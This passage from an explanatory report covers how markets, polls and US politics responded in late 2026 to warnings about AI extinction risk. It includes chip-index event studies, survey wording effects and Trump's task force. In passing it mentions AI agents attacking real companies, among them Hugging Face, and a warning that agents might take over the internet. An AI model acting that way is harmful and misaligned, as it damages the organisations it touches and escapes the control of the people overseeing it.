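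An abnormal return of 5% in a day is large, but chip investors had got used to big moves that summer. National Business Daily reported that the index was up 6% at one point on 4 August and down 6% at one point on 18 August.

A 5% loss might reflect a small chance of a much larger one. If there were a one in ten chance that a slowdown would halve chip makers' future profits, and a nine in ten chance that profits would be unaffected, their shares should lose about 5% of their value. So shares could fall even if investors thought the AI companies probably wouldn't slow down, as long as they thought a slowdown more likely than they had on Friday.

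### Extinction or slower spending?

Software firms rose while chip makers fell, which fits a fear of slower AI spending much better than a growing fear of extinction. If investors had become more afraid of extinction, both groups should have fallen. ServiceNow, Adobe and Workday sell the kind of software investors had been worrying about since February.

The fall in the wider market was too small to reflect much new fear of extinction. If a 10% risk of extinction over ten years takes 8% or 9% off the price of a share, a fall of 0.48% corresponds to an increase of about half a percentage point in that risk. Even that is probably too high, because investors had several other reasons to sell that day. An investor who had thought the risk negligible and then accepted Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% should have wanted to pay far less for shares.

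But the calculation cannot rule out that fear of extinction affected the market and other news offset the effect. It also measures only Monday's change, and investors who had already believed in a large risk for years would have had no reason to sell that day.

Cybersecurity shares rose about twice as much as the other software shares in the table, which needs a further explanation. Amodei had warned that AI agents might take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Investors who took this seriously might expect companies to spend more on protection, as Singh had argued four days earlier. If so, they were responding to the danger of AI as well as to the possible slowdown, but they were assuming that customers would survive the danger and pay for protection against it. CrowdStrike, which Malek had cited as an example of how an AI failure might hurt investors, was one of the day's biggest gainers.

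Government bonds should be a better test than shares, but that day they were harder to interpret. The yield on 30-year US government bonds rose to 5.38%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026), so their prices fell. Taken alone, this fits a fear of extinction better than a fear of slower AI spending, but yields on ordinary bonds like these also rise when investors expect more inflation, and they had good reasons to expect it.

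### Oil, interest rates and other causes

Oil prices had risen after Saudi Arabia shut a pipeline that bypasses the Strait of Hormuz. Brent crude, the international benchmark, traded above $108 a barrel in the morning and settled at $105.68, about 1% higher than on Friday. iNews24 reported that the yield on ten-year US government bonds passed 5% during the day, its highest level since October 2023, before easing to 4.987%. Friday's inflation figures had been high, and traders saw a roughly 90% chance that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, would raise interest rates on Wednesday.

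Any of these could push share prices down. Higher interest rates are especially bad for companies whose profits lie mostly in the future, including many AI companies. AP noted that AI shares had already been under pressure because investors thought they had become too expensive.

Oil and interest rates can account for much of the S&P 500's small loss, but the gap between chip makers and software firms almost certainly came from the news about AI. Higher rates should have hurt Adobe and CrowdStrike as well as Nvidia, and a rise of about 1% in the oil price gave investors little reason to sell shares in optical fibre companies.

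On Tuesday, with no fresh call for a slowdown, the S&P 500 fell another 0.52% and the Nasdaq 0.84%. 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 0.5% as Tech Leads Broad Market Retreat* (2026) attributed the falls to the expected rise in interest rates. Tuesday therefore gives a rough idea of the effect of rate worries, and the market as a whole fell slightly more that day than on the first trading day after Amodei's essay.

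### What analysts thought would happen

Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that a slowdown would hurt sellers of AI equipment more than their biggest customers. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have to keep building data centres if AI keeps improving quickly, but he said they can "just digest what they have" if progress slows. Their revenue could then keep growing while their costs fell. Amazon did something similar after the pandemic, when it cut back on building warehouses.

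A company that brings in $100 billion a year from its operations and spends $80 billion of it on new data centres has $20 billion left. If it halves that spending, it has $60 billion left, but its suppliers lose half of their orders. This would explain why communication services, the part of the S&P 500 that includes Alphabet and Meta, closed 2.8% higher while the technology sector fell 1.7%.

Luria did not expect any of this to happen soon. He pointed out that no company had announced a moratorium on training, and said that "until they say that, they're not actually slowing down". He thought either everyone would agree to slow down or everyone would race.

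Deutsche Bank's analysts also found it hard to imagine companies stepping back while their rivals spent more, according to Fan. The research firm Bernstein told investors not to worry too much. It said that a slowdown is not a pause, and that most demand for AI chips now comes from inference, which is running finished models for customers, rather than from training new ones. Bernstein's argument would hold even if the companies did what Amodei asked, because a company that trains its next model more slowly still needs chips to serve the people using the current one.

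The argument is weaker over several years. People use AI more partly because it keeps getting better, so slower progress would eventually mean fewer new uses and fewer chips needed to run them. Charu Chanana of the investment bank Saxo said that investors had priced AI shares for continued fast improvement as well as strong demand. She also worried about oversupply, because Samsung and SK Hynix were planning to spend more than $500 billion on new chip factories in South Korea. Steve Sosnick of Interactive Brokers thought a real cut in capital spending would have far-reaching effects on the economy, because that spending had driven the boom.

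Technology analyst Dan Ives argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta and other developers could catch up. He also said that China was not slowing down, and mentioned that the Chinese developer Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, had just raised $5 billion.

Investors in Hong Kong do not seem to have agreed with him about China. Caixin reported that Zhipu's shares fell 9.1% on Monday and those of its competitor MiniMax fell 6.5%. Zhipu was issuing new shares and convertible bonds, which reduce existing owners' stakes, so its fall may have had more to do with the $5 billion, but that does not explain MiniMax's fall.

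A few people dismissed the warnings. Michael Burry, who became famous for betting against the American housing market before 2008, wrote that large companies use such talk to hold back smaller competitors. If he was right, the leading developers should have gained from the essay. But OpenAI and Anthropic were not publicly traded, so there was no simple way to check whether their value had risen.

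### The recovery

Share prices recovered most of the fall within a week. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates on Wednesday 16 September, for the first time in three years. Share prices rose sharply on Thursday, which *Stocks Soar as Fed Uncertainty Fades* (Venema, 2026) attributed to lower bond yields and a surge in technology shares. The chip index gained 3.1% that day. The Chinese technology site TMTPost (2026) reported that the Nasdaq closed at 26,418. That was above its level of 26,333 on the Friday before the sell-off.

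The chip index probably took one day longer to recover. On the morning of 14 September it stood at 11,114.65, down 6%, according to a National Business Daily bulletin (2026), so it must have closed at about 11,820 on Friday 11 September. A similar bulletin (2026) a week later put it at 12,279.52, up 3%, which implies a close of about 11,920 on Friday 18 September. Despite Monday's fall, the index therefore gained almost 1% between the two Friday closes.

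The S&P 500 hardly changed over the same week. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies with fewer technology shares, fell 1.7% in its worst week since March, according to The Brussels Times' *Nasdaq surges to a new record as AI stocks drive Wall Street* (2026). So the companies most exposed to an AI slowdown did better that week than many that had little to do with AI.

On Monday 21 September the Nasdaq closed at a record high for the first time since 2 June, and the chip index gained another 4.3%. Intel rose 12%, and AMD, which competes with Nvidia, reached a market value of $1 trillion for the first time. The Straits Times' *Nasdaq notches record-high close, AI optimism reignites and US Treasury yields retreat* (2026) reported that investors saw signs that AI spending was still growing, despite the safety warnings. Oil prices had also fallen, and the ten-year Treasury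 yield had dropped back below 5%.

The recovery is hard to explain if investors seriously feared extinction. Neither Hubinger nor Amodei had withdrawn his warning, and alignment was still unsolved a week later. But the outlook for spending had changed. No leading company had announced a halt to training, President Trump had opposed a slowdown, and chip orders were still arriving. Investors may also have moved on to other news, as they often do.

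Chip makers' shares recovered so quickly that an event study's estimate of the effect of Amodei's essay depends on the window used. The essay seems to have lowered the shares by about 5% over one day, but not at all over one week. The one-week result does not prove that the essay had no lasting effect, because that week also included a central bank decision and several days of news about oil and chip orders. The one-day result probably exaggerates the effect, because investors had little time to judge how serious the proposals were.

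On 6 October the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq closed at records of 7,818.93 and 27,599.79, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026). Nvidia's market value was approaching $6 trillion. The chip index was about 12% higher than on the Friday before Amodei's essay reached the markets.

Bond yields had risen too. The 30-year yield was near 5.65%, close to levels not seen since 2002 and more than a quarter of a percentage point higher than on 14 September. Higher inflation and rising official interest rates are much simpler explanations for the increase than fear of extinction, and some investors may also have expected AI to make the economy grow faster. If fear of extinction had caused the whole increase, it would correspond to an extra risk of nearly 3% over ten years, but shares should then have fallen, and they were at a record.

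### OpenAI waits and Anthropic goes ahead

The two companies at the centre of the argument were both planning to go public. In an interview on 12 September, the day Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman said it would be unwise for OpenAI to do so in 2026. Fan reported that his reason was safety, and Xinhua gave the new listing date as 2027.

Some reports listed the delay among the causes of Monday's sell-off. It may have contributed, especially for SoftBank, which would have to wait longer for a market price on its OpenAI stake and an easy way to sell some of it. OpenAI might also buy fewer chips while it waited to raise money. But attentive investors already knew about the plan to list in 2027, which Yicai had reported in a headline on 23 August, so the news should not have moved prices much. Hearing it from Altman himself may still have removed any remaining doubt.

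OpenAI had paused some of its training in August. Once listed, it would have to explain such decisions to shareholders who may have bought the shares for fast growth, so the listing could affect safety. Waiting avoids that pressure for a year, but OpenAI will have to find the money for its computers elsewhere.

In mid-September, Anthropic reportedly still expected to list on the Nasdaq stock exchange that autumn. It had looked for another way to protect itself from impatient shareholders. According to a Yicai headline of 19 August, the company intended to give its founders shares with extra votes, in addition to a trust that already had a role in its governance. If that works, the founders could slow down or speed up even if most other shareholders objected.

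Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares on 14 September, so there was no share price from which to judge how investors thought a slowdown would affect them. The closest substitutes, SoftBank, Zhipu and MiniMax, all fell. This suggests that investors saw slower progress as bad for the companies that build AI models as well as for those that sell them equipment. The evidence is weak, because SoftBank and Zhipu had other reasons to fall, and Zhipu and MiniMax are much smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI.

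Singh had told Peck that a company wants public attention when it is presenting itself to investors before a share sale. That may be true of a warning that AI is powerful, but a promise to develop AI more slowly should lead investors who believe it to expect lower sales for at least a few years.

### The larger falls of October and November

After the record highs of 6 October, the chip index fell for eight trading days in a row, from 13,217.82 to 11,137.29, a loss of 15.7%, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close* (2026). That returned it almost exactly to its 14 September close.

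The wider market again fell much less than chip shares: between 6 and 19 October the S&P 500 lost 1.6% and the chip index 14.4%. If chip shares normally move 1.7 times as much as the market, they should have lost about 2.7%, so the abnormal return was nearly −12%. That is more than twice the figure for the day after Amodei's essay, though unrelated news has more time to affect prices over nearly two weeks than in a single day.

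EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Gains 1.61% After Weekly Loss Exceeded 11%* (2026) linked the weekly loss to the cost of financing AI. Companies had been borrowing heavily to build data centres, and at high interest rates a data centre has to earn more before it makes a profit. Each extra percentage point of interest on $10 billion of debt adds $100 million a year to a project's costs.

Government bond yields alone cannot explain the timing. The ten-year yield was 5.15% on 19 October, slightly below the 5.28% it had touched on 6 October. If financing was the cause, investors must have been worried about how far AI companies' borrowing rates would exceed the government's, or about how long lenders would keep lending. The small fall in yields also counts against a growing fear of extinction, which should have pushed them up.

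An investor who sold Nvidia in October because data centres might lose money was not acting on a fear that AI will cause human extinction. Many people who think AI spending will not pay for itself expect AI to be less useful than its makers hope, while people who fear extinction mostly expect it to be far more capable. The two worries are hard to combine, although strong competition could keep profits low even for very powerful AI.

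On 5 November the chip index fell 12.25%, about twice as much as on 14 September. Weak sales are an unlikely cause. EconoTimes' *September Chip Sales Rise 146.8% Before Chip Index Falls 12.25%* (2026) reported that the world bought $172.6 billion worth of chips in September, nearly two and a half times as much as a year earlier. The industry published this figure only two days before the fall. Investors may have been worried about whether customers could keep finding the money to order chips at that rate in later years.

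A fall in chip shares alone cannot show whether investors feared extinction, slower spending or something else. Calls to slow AI development may have added to investors' doubts about future chip orders that autumn. But the September fall was the only one that reporters blamed mainly on those calls, and chip shares recovered by the end of that week.

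## What polls show about public fear

Investors gave little sign in 2026 of fearing extinction, but many ordinary people tell pollsters that they do. The share depends heavily on the question. In May 2023, 61% of Americans believed AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say*. Three years later, Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% of American voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. At the end of September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of adults were concerned about a threat to human survival. Because each pollster asked a different question, these figures do not show that fear fell and then rose.

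Two other polls came out soon after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Dario Amodei called for a slower pace. The London firm Public First ran one for Politico, and Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives its main results. The other, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. The polling company YouGov has the longest record. It first asked Americans about AI and extinction within two weeks of the pause letter.

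| When | Pollster | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | YouGov | 20,810 adults | How concerned they were that AI will end the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| May 2023 | Reuters/Ipsos | Adults | Whether AI could threaten civilisation | 61% believed it could |
| October 2025 | Yahoo/YouGov | Adults | How likely AI was to destroy humanity | 53% thought it likely |
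| 29 May–3 June 2026 | The Argument | 3,008 registered voters | How likely AI was to make humanity extinct | 27% thought it likely |
| 13–15 September 2026 | Politico/Public First | 2,064 adults | How large the risk was that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% thought it at least moderate |
| Published 18 September 2026 | CBS News | Adults | Whether AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most were worried |
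| Published 30 September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | Adults | How concerned they were that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

### Where the 63% came from

The 63% figure appeared on 16 September in a Common Dreams headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). It is the sum of three answers in the Politico poll, which Public First carried out online in the three days after Amodei's essay. Anadolu Agency reports that 17% of respondents called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", 20% saw a "significant" risk and 26% saw a moderate one. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that another 22% thought the risk was very small or zero, which leaves about 15% who gave some other answer or had no opinion.

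It is fair to add the three groups together but not to call the total "fear", because respondents were rating the size of a risk. The largest group chose the mildest description, and without it the total is 37%. Landymore's headline, which describes a terrified majority, is even further from what people told Public First.

Even the 17% is hard to interpret. Someone can be almost certain that advanced AI *could* destroy humanity without expecting it to happen.

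Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) found that the same share of adults, 63%, gave a worried answer a year earlier, but the match is a coincidence. The Bullfinch Group asked them whether AI could be used dangerously in the next few years, for instance to develop weapons or blackmail users. Someone who had never thought about extinction could easily say yes.

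### "Could", "likely" and "concerned"

The same opinion can count as fear of AI in some polls and not in others. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction, the median answer among AI researchers in 2023, would be among the 61% who agreed in the Reuters/Ipsos poll that AI could threaten civilisation. They might well be among the 73% who told Quinnipiac they were concerned. But they would tell The Argument that extinction was unlikely, so they would not be counted in its 27%.

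"Concerned" is the hardest of these words to interpret, because it can refer to how likely an event is or how bad it would be. Most parents are concerned about house fires without expecting one. A 1% chance of extinction might make a sensible person very concerned.

People also say they are concerned about a great many things. After its first poll, YouGov ran another on 7–11 April 2023 in which it asked 1,000 adult citizens about nine possible causes of human extinction. These are the shares who were at least somewhat concerned about each:

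| Possible cause of extinction | Concerned |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% |
| World war | 66% |
| Pandemic | 53% |
| Climate change | 52% |
| AI | 46% |
| Act of God | 42% |
| Asteroid impact | 37% |
| Global inability to have children | 31% |
| Alien invasion | 25% |

A quarter of Americans told a pollster that they were concerned about aliens wiping out humanity, and one person in ten was concerned about all nine threats in the poll. The 46% figure for AI must therefore partly reflect general unease, or a wish to give the interviewer an answer.

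Earlier in the same poll, before mentioning any cause, YouGov asked about human extinction in general, and only 43% were concerned. That is inconsistent with the 66% for nuclear weapons, since anyone who worries about nuclear extinction is worrying about extinction. Naming a cause seems to bring the danger to mind, as it did for the AI researchers whose estimates rose when the question mentioned loss of control.

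The time span in the question matters at least as much. In that poll, 18% of people thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, compared with 51% within a thousand years. People who say yes to a question about what AI might "eventually" or "someday" do may therefore include many who don't expect any trouble in their own lifetimes.

None of this fully explains why 53% of adults thought in October 2025 that AI was likely to destroy humanity, while only 27% of registered voters thought extinction likely the following June. Both questions were about likelihood, but the polls covered different populations, and "destroy humanity" may sound broader than "go extinct" because it could include a ruined world with survivors. The choice of answers can also matter. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 44% thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but "somewhat likely"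 is an easy option for someone who is unsure.

### Did September 2026 change minds?

The safest way to measure a change in opinion is to ask the same question again. Comparing different pollsters can be misleading, as polls on the pace of AI development show. In January 2026, a Fox News poll found that 59% of voters thought AI was moving too quickly, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026) put the figure at 71% of adults in May. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported 64%, from AP-NORC interviews with 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. The drop after May is far more likely to reflect a difference between the pollsters than a real trend, which would mean that Americans relaxed about AI in the same month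 that its developers gave their most widely read warning.

YouGov has asked several times how concerned people are, "if at all", about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The share who said they were concerned was 46% in April 2023. It was 43% that November, according to YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023). YouGov (2025) then recorded 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a similar result from a survey at the end of 2024, in which 36% of 1,110 adults were concerned about AI ending the human race.

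Concern was high in the spring of 2023, when the subject was new and widely reported, fell over the next year and a half, and had partly recovered by the middle of 2025. The recovery is uncertain because the June poll had a margin of error of about four points, and if the March poll was of similar size, a rise of six points is only just more than chance might produce. But Gallup (2026) found a similar dip with a different question. The share of Americans who believe AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026.

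In mid-September 2026, YouGov again asked Americans about AI ending the human race. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. The 19-point rise among liberals is too large to be chance, but it may have happened at any point in those three years. Americans in general were already becoming more pessimistic about AI before Coxon resigned. Between December 2024 and June 2025, the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% to 47%.

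Quinnipiac found little change on a narrower question between March and September 2026. In September, 53% of adults thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34% thought the opposite. This is decent evidence that September's news did not transform opinion about AI as a whole, but it is weak evidence about fear of extinction, because a person can find a chatbot useful at work and still have begun to worry about future AI.

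*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a YouGov poll on 18–21 September, reports a larger shift in opinion. The events of September probably made some people more worried, but these polls cannot separate their effect on fear of extinction from the longer rise that came before.

### Believing it without voting on it

Salience is how much an issue weighs with people when they vote or rank problems, not what they believe about it. The Argument's poll found that 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI was likely but did not name AI as a top-two issue.

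Jain and the magazine summarised this as voters who "don't care", which is too strong. Voters could choose only two issues, so someone who put AI third would be counted as not caring. Even so, more than nine in ten of the people who thought extinction likely ranked at least two other issues above AI.

The same figures suggest that most of the voters who cared most about AI did so for reasons other than extinction. While 27% of voters thought extinction likely, 25% thought so without ranking AI, which leaves only about 2% who thought extinction likely and also ranked AI. That is roughly a third of the 6% who ranked AI at all, though rounding makes the fraction uncertain.

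Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found a similar contrast when it asked people to choose between dangers. In its poll of 2,444 American adults on 14 April 2023, only about 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction (Rethink Priorities, 2023), while 46% told YouGov that month that they were concerned. Both results can be right, because someone who worries about nuclear war, pandemics, the climate and AI can tell YouGov they are concerned about each, but can give Rethink Priorities only one answer. The Rethink Priorities question measures how AI compares with other dangers. Even someone who picked AI might not vote on it.

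Jain argued that a danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then move fast. He gave the example of *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court ruling that protected abortion rights. Ending it was unpopular in advance, but polls did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the court overturned it. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make AI as important to voters.

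The comparison works better for job losses than for extinction. Voters could punish politicians after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe*, but extinction would leave no voters, so a smaller disaster would have to alarm people first. The Argument's poll also predates the September warnings and OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so more voters may have come to rank AI high among their concerns by the midterm elections in November.

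Another possibility is that some people do not hold the belief very firmly. Telling a pollster that humanity is likely to go extinct has no consequences for the respondent. In 2023, 18% of Americans told YouGov that the human race would probably end within a decade. That belief would be a good reason to stop saving for old age, but YouGov did not ask whether any of them had stopped.

### Jobs, misuse and electricity bills

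When pollsters ask about several worries about AI, extinction usually ranks well down the list. In a YouGov poll of 1,112 adult citizens on 27–30 June 2025, 63% were *very* concerned about misleading video and audio deepfakes, 50% about people becoming more dependent on technology, 49% about a loss of human creativity and drive, and 16% about the end of the human race.

In March 2026, YouGov asked Americans about technology in general rather than AI. *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 41% were at least somewhat concerned that some technology would end the human race, about half the share concerned about technology's effects on misinformation (84%) or personal privacy (83%).

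Job losses are a more common worry. In the Gallup survey, nearly eight in ten adults expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade (Semafor, *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*). But only 35% of workers in YouGov's June 2025 poll were concerned about losing their own job or some of their hours because of AI, the same share as in July 2023. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota who worried about his own job, told Ortutay and Sanders (2026), for *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, that he could picture self-driving trucks running on his motorway around the clock.

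In a poll that RealClearPolling described in February 2026, 29% of people said higher electricity costs were their biggest concern, 24% said blackouts and 21% said job losses as AI improves. This fits Jain's point about dangers that people can see, because an electricity bill arrives every month.

When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% of respondents chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. The second fear is closer to the one Hinton and Yudkowsky describe. But some of the 52% may also have had extinction in mind, since someone might use AI to create a deadly virus.

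AP-NORC's poll looks like an exception, because about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Roughly as many said the same about protecting workers. But "human control" is a broad phrase, and one respondent may have been thinking of superintelligence while another was thinking of a chatbot that would not put them through to a person. Respondents could also call every goal important, so the poll does not show which they would give up first.

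### Slowing, stopping and regulating

Most Americans want AI development to slow down, and far fewer want it to stop, according to a September CBS poll. Quinnipiac found similar results. Given four options for what American AI companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety.

In Politico's poll, 48% said AI was already "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted it to continue because of the benefits. Support for stopping seems higher than in Quinnipiac's poll, where some people chose a slower pace instead. Politico didn't offer that option, and some of the 48% would probably have chosen it.

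In April 2023, soon after the Future of Life Institute published its letter, 69% of Americans told YouGov they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 13% were opposed. Support has not necessarily fallen since. The 2023 question was about a short, partial pause, which is a much smaller request than an open-ended one, and it did not mention any benefits that people would lose.

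YouGov also tested whether its wording had produced that result. The question had told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders wanted the pause and feared "profound risks to society and humanity". In the second April poll, YouGov randomly gave each person one of three versions:

| Version of the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| No arguments from either side | 57% | 22% |
| The original, with the leaders' fears | 61% | 19% |
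| The original plus the critics' reply | 60% | 20% |

The arguments made almost no difference. The original wording got 61% in this test and 69% a few days earlier, a larger gap than between any two versions in the test. Only about 330 people saw each version, so chance could explain part of the gap. The second poll also asked different questions beforehand and included only citizens. In both polls, 46% were concerned about extinction, even though YouGov had removed the earlier questions that might have frightened people.

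Regulation is more popular than slowing or stopping AI development. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of making AI developers meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", with 9% opposed. Because the question mentioned a drawback, this is better evidence of support than the 91% who thought it important for the country to establish guardrails. The question did not mention competition with China, the usual argument against regulation. But in AP-NORC's poll, slightly under half of adults thought competing with China should be a high priority, far fewer than wanted AI kept under human control.

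People have much less faith in those who might regulate AI. In January, 36% of voters in the Fox News poll were confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly, down from 39% in 2023. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% disapproved of how President Trump was handling it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet about half of Politico's respondents thought those leaders sincerely believed their own warnings about AI killing humanity, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

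### Party, age and use of AI

Fear of AI used to have little to do with politics. In 2023 conservatives were slightly more likely than liberals to worry about AI ending the human race. In October 2025 Clearer Thinking studied 16 concerns about AI and found that political alignment had no significant effect on how worried people were overall.

A gap had appeared by 2026. In May, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was advancing too fast. In a Fox News poll that spring, 53% of Republicans had a favourable opinion of AI, while 61% of Democrats had an unfavourable one, as did 64% of independents. The September polls found these differences:

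| Question | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters |
|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity (Politico) | 70% | 60% |
| Pause AI development (Politico) | 58% | 44% |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | 76% | 54% |
| The risks of AI are very serious (Economist/YouGov) | 53% | 29% |

The gap is smallest for the destruction of humanity, and the 17% who were "almost certain" were split evenly between Harris and Trump voters. Most Republicans still think AI is developing too fast, although President Trump has played down the danger and opposed a slowdown. Liberals have become more worried since 2023, while conservatives are about as worried as they were then. If Trump has contributed to the gap, it may be by keeping his supporters' concern from rising too.

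Young people have feared AI more than old people from the beginning. In April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Some of this gap has nothing to do with AI, because young adults were also more concerned about asteroids, aliens and human extinction in general. Concern about nuclear weapons and world war did not differ by age. By 2026 young adults had also become warier of AI's more ordinary effects, especially on jobs (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*).

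Using AI seems to make people like it more without making them less afraid that it will end humanity. In June 2025, 51% of people who used it at least weekly expected it to be good for society, and 27% expected it to be bad. YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit how US* (2026) found that in March 2026, 62% of those who had seen others use AI but never tried it expected mostly or entirely negative effects. In April 2023, however, 63% of frequent users were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used it.

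Regular users may be more worried because they have a better sense of how capable AI is. Age could equally explain the difference, since young people use AI more, as CBS News (2026) found in its earlier polls, and are also more worried about extinction. The people who already used AI often in April 2023 were also an unusual group, so the pattern may not have lasted now that many more people do.

### Britain

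Since 2016, YouGov has asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. That year, 5% chose robots or AI. After the Statement on AI Risk, YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reported a sudden ten-point rise in that share. Because the question had not changed, this is better evidence than most of the American polls that the events of 2023 changed minds.

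The polls do not show that Britons are less afraid than Americans, because the questions differ. Britons can choose only three dangers, from a list that includes nuclear war and climate change as well as AI, while Americans can say they are concerned about as many as they like. Worry was also rising in Britain in 2026, when YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* on 18 September, ten days after Coxon's resignation.

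## The political response from September to December 2026

Most Americans wanted AI development to slow down in September 2026, but President Donald Trump did not. On 14 September, days after Dario Amodei published his call for a slower pace, Trump called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. That afternoon he telephoned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, at a technology conference, and Huang put the call on speaker for the audience. Specht (2026) recounts in *Who owns the AI alarm?* that Trump spent five minutes calling the fears a "sick conspiracy" and promising that nobody would slow down data centres.

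Trump's Republican Party was less united. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, favoured guardrails. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was reportedly working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but in October Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, thought a deal was a long way off. Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House committee that handles most technology bills, wanted a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue".

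Members of both chambers of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). But by 17 September the House had not debated any of the eleven that its committees had approved over the summer (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

On 16 September a group of campaign organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders that the most advanced AI systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They asked for binding safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to pass stricter laws. The signatories included the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, as well as Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, neither of which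 focuses on extinction risk.

### Trump changes his tone

Trump was still hostile the following week. On 22 September he told the United Nations General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He also wanted to rename all AI, including today's chatbots, "superintelligence", because he thought the word "artificial" made it sound fake.

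Twelve days later he announced a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. At its first meeting, in mid-October, the force ordered a report on the risks of AI in cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control", and asked Emil Michael, a defence official, to set up a system for reporting incidents (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Joe Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump repealed on his first day back in office, had singled out nearly the same risks.

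Reuters reported that in early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Both remarks are far from dismissing the fears as a "hoax", and they are compatible if he wanted officials to deal with particular dangers without a general law.

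Trump's administration had moved further than he had. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 4 December that the task force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. It also said that a bill requiring federal approval before a company releases an advanced model would, in effect, write the administration's current approach into law. In June Trump had signed an order stating that nothing in it authorised compulsory licensing.

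It is unclear why Trump announced the task force. He did so a month before Republicans did badly in the midterm elections on 3 November, so the result cannot have been his original reason. He may have been worried by polls, or by the summer's incidents in which AI agents attacked real companies. He never said that he had come to believe the extinction warnings.

### A bill to ban superintelligence

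Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, went much further than either party's leaders. On 3 September, five days before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. He and Greg Casar, a Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, published the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September.

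The bill would ban anyone from building or deploying superintelligence in the United States, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). A system counts as superintelligent if it outperforms people in most domains or mental tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, regardless of how it performs at anything else.

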